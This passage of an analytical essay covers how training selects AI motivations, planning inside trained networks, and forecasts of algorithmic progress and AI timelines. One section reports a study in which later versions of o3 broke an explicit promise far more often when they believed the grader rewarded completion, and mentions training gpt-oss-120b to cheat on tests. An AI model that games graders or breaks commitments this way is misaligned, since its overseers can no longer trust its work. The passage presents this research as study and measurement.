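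### What reinforcement selects

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from late 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris start from behavior instead. Some people predict that powerful AIs will pursue reward, others expect a patchwork of habits, and others an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris note that all three groups give the same reason, that an AI with the predicted motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards.

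On this account, training strengthens a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern causes behavior that gets it selected. When several patterns lead to equally good behavior, the outcome depends on how likely each was to begin with. Suppose an AI writes code that passes every test. It might do so to help the user, to get a high score, or to be deployed so that it can pursue some other aim. Passing the tests is equally consistent with all three. Description length can affect the starting probabilities, but so can other factors, including the text from which the AI first learned.

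A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations may change when it reflects on them. Simplicity may also do little to narrow down the remaining candidate motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that suit training as well as possible, and says there is no special reason to expect it over the others.

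Reinforcement also can't strengthen a pattern that never occurs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with a small table of prompts and possible actions. The researchers gave some actions a trait that did not affect the reward but could be correlated with it. Changes in the trait closely followed the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait's average level rises or falls according to its correlation with reproductive success. Traits correlated with reward became more common, but a trait that no action displayed could not change, however useful it would have been.

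A simple calculation shows why this matters for the effect of length. Suppose that in every round of training, a strategy's odds against all its rivals grow by a factor of $e^d$, where $d$ depends on how much more reward it earns. If its probability starts at $p_0$, then after $t$ rounds

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + d\,t$$

With $d = 0.1$, a strategy that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches even odds after about 138 rounds, and one that starts at one in a trillion takes about 276. If those probabilities correspond to descriptions of 20 and 40 bits, the extra 20 bits only double the time. But this calculation assumes that training can reinforce a strategy before trying it. If a strategy must be tried first and each round includes 10,000 attempts, the one-in-a-million strategy first appears after about 100 rounds on average, and the one-in-a-trillion strategy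 after about 100 million.

A useful strategy therefore spreads quickly once it appears, so its length slows training mainly by delaying its first appearance. A series of weaker versions can shorten that delay, because each one that earns some reward makes the next more likely. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* likewise stresses that exploration determines which policies and motivations the reward is ever applied to. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, the solution that training reaches can depend on which strategies the model happens to try early, because the ones that succeed become more frequent.

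### Planning inside trained networks

The most detailed evidence that networks learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on the game by reinforcement learning, without giving it the rules or a planning procedure. The network repeats its internal computation several times before each move. It solved more levels when the researchers gave it extra repetitions before the first move, which suggests that it used them to plan.

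In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found the plans in the network's internal activity. They trained linear readouts to predict from this activity which way the network would later push a box from each square. When they altered the activity to encode a different route, the network tended to follow the new one. The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The plans emerged in training at about the time the network began to benefit from additional computation.

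Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in a network of this design with 1.29 million weights. Some of its connections extend a planned path one square at a time. If the path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace it.

This is much closer to search than to a list of responses, and gradient descent could build it up gradually because each small improvement helps. A network that can extend a path by one square avoids some traps that a network without this ability falls into, and one that can extend it by two squares avoids a few more. The same connections also work everywhere on the board.

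Running time also affected what this kind of network learned. In an earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit of additional computation appeared early in training, then slowly faded on the easier levels but not on the harder ones. Training may have replaced planning with ready-made responses where these were good enough, as Hubinger and colleagues' argument about running time would predict. Or the network may just have become faster at planning. On some levels it moved back and forth before pushing, although every step carried a small penalty, and it did this less often when given additional computation.

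Planning has also appeared in less orderly environments. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent agents to explore, remember patches of food and survive in randomly generated arenas. The agents developed what the researchers call implicit future planning, which only methods borrowed from neuroscience could reveal. Nobody has yet shown that the agents compare alternatives, so this is weaker evidence of search than the Sokoban results.

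In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network in Leela Chess Zero without the explicit tree search it normally runs with. They selected puzzles in which the network found a single best line of play. A simple readout from its internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on the square where a future move would land often changed the network's current move.

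The way Leela was trained made look-ahead much easier to discover. Its network learns to imitate the moves that an explicit tree search selects, so its training loss falls whenever it predicts those moves slightly better. Looking one move further ahead improves its predictions, even if the network can't yet look two moves further.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found something similar when the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". Its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. In tests on 25 poems, inserting a different word before the model began the second line made it end the line with that word 70% of the time. The model's training only rewarded predicting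 the next token, but a rough guess at the rhyme makes the words before it slightly easier to predict.

Only the Sokoban network clearly builds alternative plans and discards the ones that fail. The chess network represents a future move without necessarily comparing many lines, and the language model holds a couple of candidate words. None of the experiments found the separate, explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Networks can learn important parts of an optimizer, and the Sokoban network learned most of one, but these experiments don't establish that large models contain general-purpose optimizers with their own objectives.

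### A search that networks struggle to learn

Finding a path through a graph, a set of points with connections between some of them, is a good test of whether a short description makes search easy to learn. Breadth-first search solves the problem in the same few lines of code, however large the graph. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on an effectively unlimited supply of these problems. Each input listed the connections, a starting point and a goal, and the network had to pick the next step on a path to the goal.

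Some networks learned a real search algorithm. They tracked the set of points reachable from every point at once. Each layer merged these sets, which could double the distance they covered. A three-layer network could search up to about eight steps ahead, and a six-layer network up to about 64.

The networks learned to search when Saparov and colleagues balanced the training examples so that near and distant goals were equally common, but not when the examples were ordinary random graphs. In most random graphs the goal is close to the start, so a rule that looks only a step or two ahead is nearly always right.

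The balanced examples could explain this result in two ways. They rule out the shallow rules, which are also shorter, so a learner that picked the shortest program consistent with its data would need these examples too. They also increase gradually in difficulty, so a network that can look two steps ahead scores better than one that can look only one step ahead, and so on up to the longest paths.

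The effect of graph size is harder to explain by length. As the graphs got larger, the networks had more trouble learning to search, until training failed. Neither adding weights nor letting the networks write out intermediate steps solved the problem. Yet the description of the search program hardly grows with the graph. In Python, the program is the same for every size. Even in a transformer, which has no loops, doubling the distance requires only about one more layer of the same kind.

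Training found a working algorithm for Sokoban, chess and rhyme but struggled with large graphs and parity. Whether an incomplete version of the algorithm already improves the score predicts these results better than program length does. That depends on the training data and the architecture, so it can't be worked out from the length of the finished program alone. A preference for short programs may still help to decide among solutions that training can reach. None of these experiments compared the length of the learned search with that of the rules it replaced, so they can't show how large this effect is.

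### Rules that work in every environment

Reinforcement learning may also favor the simple rule of doing whatever earns the most reward, which needs no elaborate search. This is hard to detect, because a model that follows this rule behaves the same way as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

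Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

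| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure is based on about 300 attempts. Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model that reads about the grader's preferences in a prompt may recognize the test and answer accordingly. Across 14 coding evaluations with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

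The results show that these models' behavior depended more and more on what they believed the grader rewarded, but not how the models processed those beliefs. A reward-seeker in this sense therefore needn't contain an inner optimizer. Not every training run produces the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such change. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so it's unclear which difference explains the contrasting results.

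Length alone doesn't explain the trend in o3. "Do what the grader rewards" is a short rule for any model that already has the concept of a grader. Its length presumably stayed about the same throughout the run, but training had reinforced it more often by the end.

*Physics of RL* gives a toy model of why variety in training could matter. Each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or a rule specific to that task. Practice makes either one more effective, but reasoning about reward may carry over better to other tasks. Suppose practice in one environment counts a tenth as much in every other. With 100 environments, a habit useful in all of them gets about 11 times as much practice as a habit useful in only one. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific rules, then adding environments eventually makes it dominant.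 This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument about diversity. Both arguments depend more on where a strategy is useful than on how short its description is.

Length still counts against a strategy in this model. The number of environments needed rises as the starting probability falls, approximately following a power law. If each additional bit of description halves the starting probability, it multiplies the number of environments needed by a constant factor. A long enough description would therefore require more environments than any realistic training run could include.

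Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, develops a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested the framework on language models in several kinds of reinforcement learning.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model that assumes getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. Its author considers this assumption unrealistic. A commenter added that arithmetic also carries over from task to task and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should strengthen arithmetic and careful reading for the same reason, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over competent work. Reward-seeking is favored only if it gains reward that those skills don't, as it can when a grader accepts answers that only look correct.

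## How can a forecaster use these measures?

A forecaster can't calculate the search cost of an algorithm that nobody has found, but they can assign probabilities to the possible costs and compare those costs with the amount of searching that people will do each year.

### A simple arrival model

Owen Cotton-Barratt describes such a model in an essay on problems of unknown difficulty. He assumes that a problem stays unsolved until researchers have spent some amount $D$ on it, at which point they solve it. If we don't know $D$ even to within a factor of ten, we can spread our belief evenly over its order of magnitude. A cost between $10^{27}$ and $10^{28}$ operations is then as likely as one between $10^{34}$ and $10^{35}$. If the lowest plausible cost is $x$ and the highest is $y$, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches $z$ is

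$$\frac{\log(z/x)}{\log(y/x)}$$

Every tenfold increase in total search adds the same amount to this chance. Once researchers have done some amount of search without success, the forecaster rules out the possibility that less search would have been enough and replaces $x$ with that amount.

Suppose ten orders of magnitude are left and total search triples every year. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so the first year covers 0.477 of the ten orders of magnitude, and the chance of finding the algorithm that year is about 4.8%. If nothing turns up, the next year's chance is 5.0%, because slightly less of the range is left. After ten failed years, the chance for the following year is 9.1%.

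A more efficient searcher can cover far more. Suppose an AI system gets as much out of one operation as earlier searchers got out of a thousand. Once it has used as many operations as all of them combined, total search has grown about a thousandfold. That covers three of the ten orders of magnitude, which gives a 30% chance.

| Orders of magnitude left | Chance in the first year | Chance within ten years | Chance from a thousandfold gain |
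|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 48% | 30% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 24% | 15% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 6% |

The result depends mostly on the range, which the forecaster has to guess. For human-level intelligence, the evolution anchor of $10^{41}$ operations is a possible upper end of the range, unless evolution was very lucky. If researchers have done the equivalent of $10^{26}$ operations so far, fifteen orders of magnitude are left and the first-year chance is 3.2%.

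The post *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses the same formula to warn against relying on a single best guess. Someone who is sure a problem needs 1.5 times the planned effort will think doubling the effort guarantees success. If their estimate of the effort needed instead spans ten orders of magnitude, doubling the effort adds only three percentage points to the chance of success.

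### Objections to an even spread

A forecaster can't spread belief evenly over every order of magnitude, because there are infinitely many, and so has to choose where the range ends. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges in the post that real beliefs are almost certainly uneven within the range too. He expects them to form a smooth hump, and in his illustration the flat distribution is wrong by not much more than a factor of two over the central part. He is considering problems so poorly understood that no tenfold range of costs holds more than about 30% of our belief.

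With a *Pareto distribution*, a forecaster doesn't have to choose an upper end. MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed one for the related question of how long it will take until we know how far away general AI is. After $z$ units of failed search, the chance that the next unit succeeds is $\alpha/z$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that reflects how hard such problems tend to be. If $\alpha$ is 0.0445, the first tripling again has a 4.8% chance of success. Every later tripling has the same chance, however many have failed, whereas with an even spread the chance rises as the upper end gets closer. A forecaster who can't defend an upper end shouldn't count on that rise.

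Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* treats research as a series of trials. If the first trial has a 1 in $N$ chance of success, one version of his rule lowers this to 1 in $N+n$ after $n$ failures. With one trial for each year since 1956 and $N = 300$, the 64 failures up to 2020 lower the annual chance only to 1 in 364. That gave a 4% chance of AI as capable as people by 2036. The result ranged from 1% to 9% as $N$ went from 1,000 to 100, so this model also depends heavily on a guess. Davidson also tried counting percentage increases in researchers or computing power as trials, because the order of magnitude of the effort needed was unknown. This raised his central estimate to 8% for researchers and 15% for computing power.

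Davidson also set aside a 10% chance that such AI is impossible. A forecaster can do the same in the arrival model for an algorithm that may not exist, which lowers the first-year chance from 4.8% to 4.3%.

A forecaster may know in advance the minimum computation a search needs. If one test of a new learning method takes $10^{24}$ operations, the search takes at least that many, so the forecaster should spread probability over the number of tests rather than the total number of operations. Researchers may also know that they aren't close to a solution. Cotton-Barratt notes that spending another $100 on fusion today will not solve it today, whatever the formula implies.

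The model also treats $D$ as fixed, although new papers and better tools reduce the work a search takes. The simplest correction is to count these improvements as gains in the searcher. A few useful building blocks could then provide a thousandfold gain without a new AI system.

### What length changes

A program's length limits the computation needed to find it, because we can always try every program up to that length. Suppose we knew that a new method takes 40 bits to specify in terms of known building blocks, and that each test takes $10^{20}$ operations. Levin search would find it within about $4.4 \times 10^{32}$ operations. If we had previously spread our probability from $10^{26}$ to $10^{36}$ operations, about a third of it would move down to this cap, creating a spike there. Cotton-Barratt describes the same kind of spike for any problem with a known slow solution.

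The chance for the coming year is still 4.8%, because no probability has moved into the range that this year's search will cover. If search triples every year, it reaches the cap in about fourteen years. For a method of 100 bits, the cap is about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations, which is too high to matter.

Length matters more after a discovery, because a shorter description takes less time to steal. An intruder who can copy a million bits a second out of a company's network unnoticed would need 75 days to take the weights of LLaMa-3.1-405B. At the same speed, a training recipe of eight million bytes, a thousand times longer than Karpathy's script, would take about a minute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project. They think that if a US company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers,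 China could probably steal the recipe and "maybe even the model weights".

Part of a recipe can also be valuable, because a 20-bit hint could make a rival's blind search about a million times shorter. When the testing organization METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

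Others can also recover information in a long description from the system's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation.

A method's length can also affect how abruptly AI progresses. A company can add a short method to existing software and run it on the computers it already owns, so the whole gain may arrive within one training run. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A method that reduced it a hundredfold would be worth about two years of ordinary progress at the best-guess rate, or between fourteen months and almost seven years across the range. A short method may bring only a small gain, however, and the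 jump would then be small too.

### Discoveries made twice

If independent groups find the same thing at nearly the same time, it was probably easy for groups like them to find. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody is almost bound to combine them. Robert Merton later called such *multiples* the normal pattern in science. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, was discovered independently by three people within a few years.

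Multiples don't show that discovery is inevitable, though, because they can be common even when many discoveries within reach are missed. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared researchers to a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. By chance alone, two or more people reach for about 26% of the apples, and nobody reaches for 37%.

The 3-SAT result is a stronger case because of its timing. The exponential time hypothesis had gone unrefuted for 27 years, or about 10,000 days, when models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted it within about a day of each other. If each group had a constant daily chance of success, averaging one success in 27 years, the chance of the second group succeeding within a day of the first would be about 1 in 10,000. It is much more likely that models at both companies had recently become good enough to refute it. Both companies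 may also have started trying at the same time, perhaps because OpenAI had published hundreds of solutions ten days earlier, which showed what was possible.

This evidence is useful for forecasting progress on similar problems, though it comes too late to forecast the algorithm. Suppose two laboratories try the same list of problems. The first solves 40 and the second solves 30, including 20 that the first also solved. The second laboratory solved half of the first one's 40, so if the two work independently, its 30 are probably about half of all the problems within reach. That puts the total at about 60. Together they have solved 50, so about ten are left. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the laboratories' models learned from the same text, they will tend to solve the same problems, which makes the estimate too low.

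### Success rates and partial results

The success rate on a batch of open problems measures a searcher's gain relative to the range of difficulty. In the arrival model, if ten orders of magnitude are left for every problem and a new system solves 10% of the problems, it has covered one order of magnitude, so its search was worth about ten times all the earlier work. If thirty orders of magnitude were left, the same 10% would mean a thousandfold gain. OpenAI's rate of just under 10%, which Computational Complexity reported, is consistent with either gain.

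A second batch could help to distinguish these two possibilities. If ten orders of magnitude were left at first, a further tenfold gain should solve one in nine of the remaining problems. If thirty were left, it should solve one in 27. This test needs a separate estimate of how much the searcher has improved, and companies would have to publish their failures as well as their successes.

Useful partial results are a good sign that a search can proceed in steps. The transformer, for example, beat older designs at the scale of its first experiments. But the rate of partial progress can be a very poor guide to when the next large gain will come. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{\omega}$ steps, and researchers have spent decades lowering $\omega$. It fell from 2.3755 to 2.3713 between 1990 and 2024. At that rate, reaching 2.25 would have taken about a thousand more years,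 but OpenAI's model reached it in October 2026.

A partial result with no practical value can still be a success for a searcher whose test is a proof. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero. A well-known method takes about $n^2$ steps, and researchers widely believed that no method could lower the exponent. In a post on Computational Complexity, William Gasarch reported that Anthropic had lowered it to 1.9992. For a billion numbers that saves 1.6% of the steps, before counting any increase in the constant factor. Anthropic also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995, according to the post. Gasarch suggested replacing the 3SUM conjecture with a limit of $n^{1.5}$, "at least until AI" beats that too. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether a partial result passes the searcher's own test,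 as well as whether anyone would pay for it.

### Progress that results don't show

A network learning a hidden parity rule makes steady progress while its error stays flat, and an AI system's chance of solving a problem can rise unseen in the same way. Suppose that a model would solve some problem once in a billion attempts, that each new model is ten times likelier to succeed, and that a laboratory makes 10,000 attempts with each. The chances of at least one success are

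$$0.001\%,\quad 0.01\%,\quad 0.1\%,\quad 1\%,\quad 10\%,\quad 63\%$$

A forecaster who counted only solved problems would probably see four or five failures and then a sudden success. To see the trend earlier, researchers could take a solution published after all the models were trained and calculate, step by step, the probability that each model assigns to it. This probability is the $P$ in Solomonoff's conceptual jump size. It underestimates the chance of success because other solutions would also work, but the trend across models may still be informative.

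This method works only when someone already knows a solution. For an undiscovered learning method, the closest substitute is to measure how quickly candidates improve with scale. Doing this in small experiments would have revealed the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, but it can also fail, as the misleading trends before Chinchilla show.

### How current forecasts treat algorithmic progress

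Most current forecasts do not model the search for a particular algorithm. They treat algorithmic progress as a smooth return on research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives a standard equation, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of the software, $E$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. A larger $\beta$ means improvements get harder to find as the software gets better, and $\lambda$ measures how much additional effort helps.

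The arrival model gives the same result if there are many methods to find. If every tenfold increase in total search yields ten more methods, and each makes software 26% more efficient, then efficiency grows in proportion to total search, since $1.26^{10}$ is about 10. Jones's equation also gives proportional growth when $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1. The smooth curve is an average over many discoveries, so it is least reliable when a few of them, such as the transformer, provide most of the gain.

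The AI Futures Project's model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is built on effort and returns of this kind. It separates coding from *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Taste is the model's closest equivalent to a better search, because a researcher with more of it gets more from each experiment. To estimate when AI will automate coding, the 2025 version extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives to task length: AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers.

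The forecasters also rely on judgment. They guess many of the model's inputs by intuition and adjust its output afterwards. In 2025, for example, Eli Lifland moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors in the model and data shortages.

In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. They used several methods to predict when a company would rather have AI than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

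| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much employees say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three extrapolate trends. The full model also includes the feedback from AI speeding up its own development. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. All the forecasters now expect this kind of AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

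Others disagree about how far these trends can be extended. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does much less well on real work than on benchmarks. He calculates that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolations from benchmarks give a length 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google did.

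None of these forecasts depends on discovering a short, radically better algorithm. Such a discovery would add to the trends, and a forecaster can use the arrival model to make a rough estimate of its probability. If AI makes total search grow 1.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, the first-year chance with ten orders of magnitude left rises from 4.8% to 8.1%. This is still much lower than the 30% chance from a thousandfold better searcher.

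### At what scale would an inner algorithm appear?

A forecaster can use the same approach to estimate how much training a network needs before it learns a particular algorithm, such as a search that looks ten steps ahead. In this case, gradient descent searches for the algorithm, and researchers can directly measure how much training this takes on easier versions of the task.

A forecaster could train small networks on problems that require looking two, four and six steps ahead, and count the computation needed for reliable success, including failed runs. Suppose the results are $10^{14}$, $10^{15.5}$ and $10^{17}$ operations. Each additional two steps then multiplies the computation by about 30, so ten steps should take about $10^{20}$ operations. If looking that far ahead is useful in only one in a thousand of a large model's training examples, and the other examples don't help the model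 learn to do it, the estimate rises to $10^{23}$.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations gives a 25% chance that the algorithm first appears as training grows from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$. Researchers can check the curve by using it to predict the eight-step result before they train that network. They should also look for parts of the algorithm in the network's internal activity, as in the Sokoban experiments, because those parts may appear before the network can solve the full task.

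Easier examples could make the algorithm appear earlier by rewarding shorter searches first, but it could also appear much later or not at all. For example, extrapolating from small graphs would have missed the failures that Saparov and colleagues found on larger ones.

In reinforcement learning, a model has to try a strategy before training can reward it, so researchers can sample the model's behavior beforehand. If a strategy never occurs in a million attempts, its probability is very likely below three in a million. But the model could still try it up to 3,000 times in a training run with a billion attempts.
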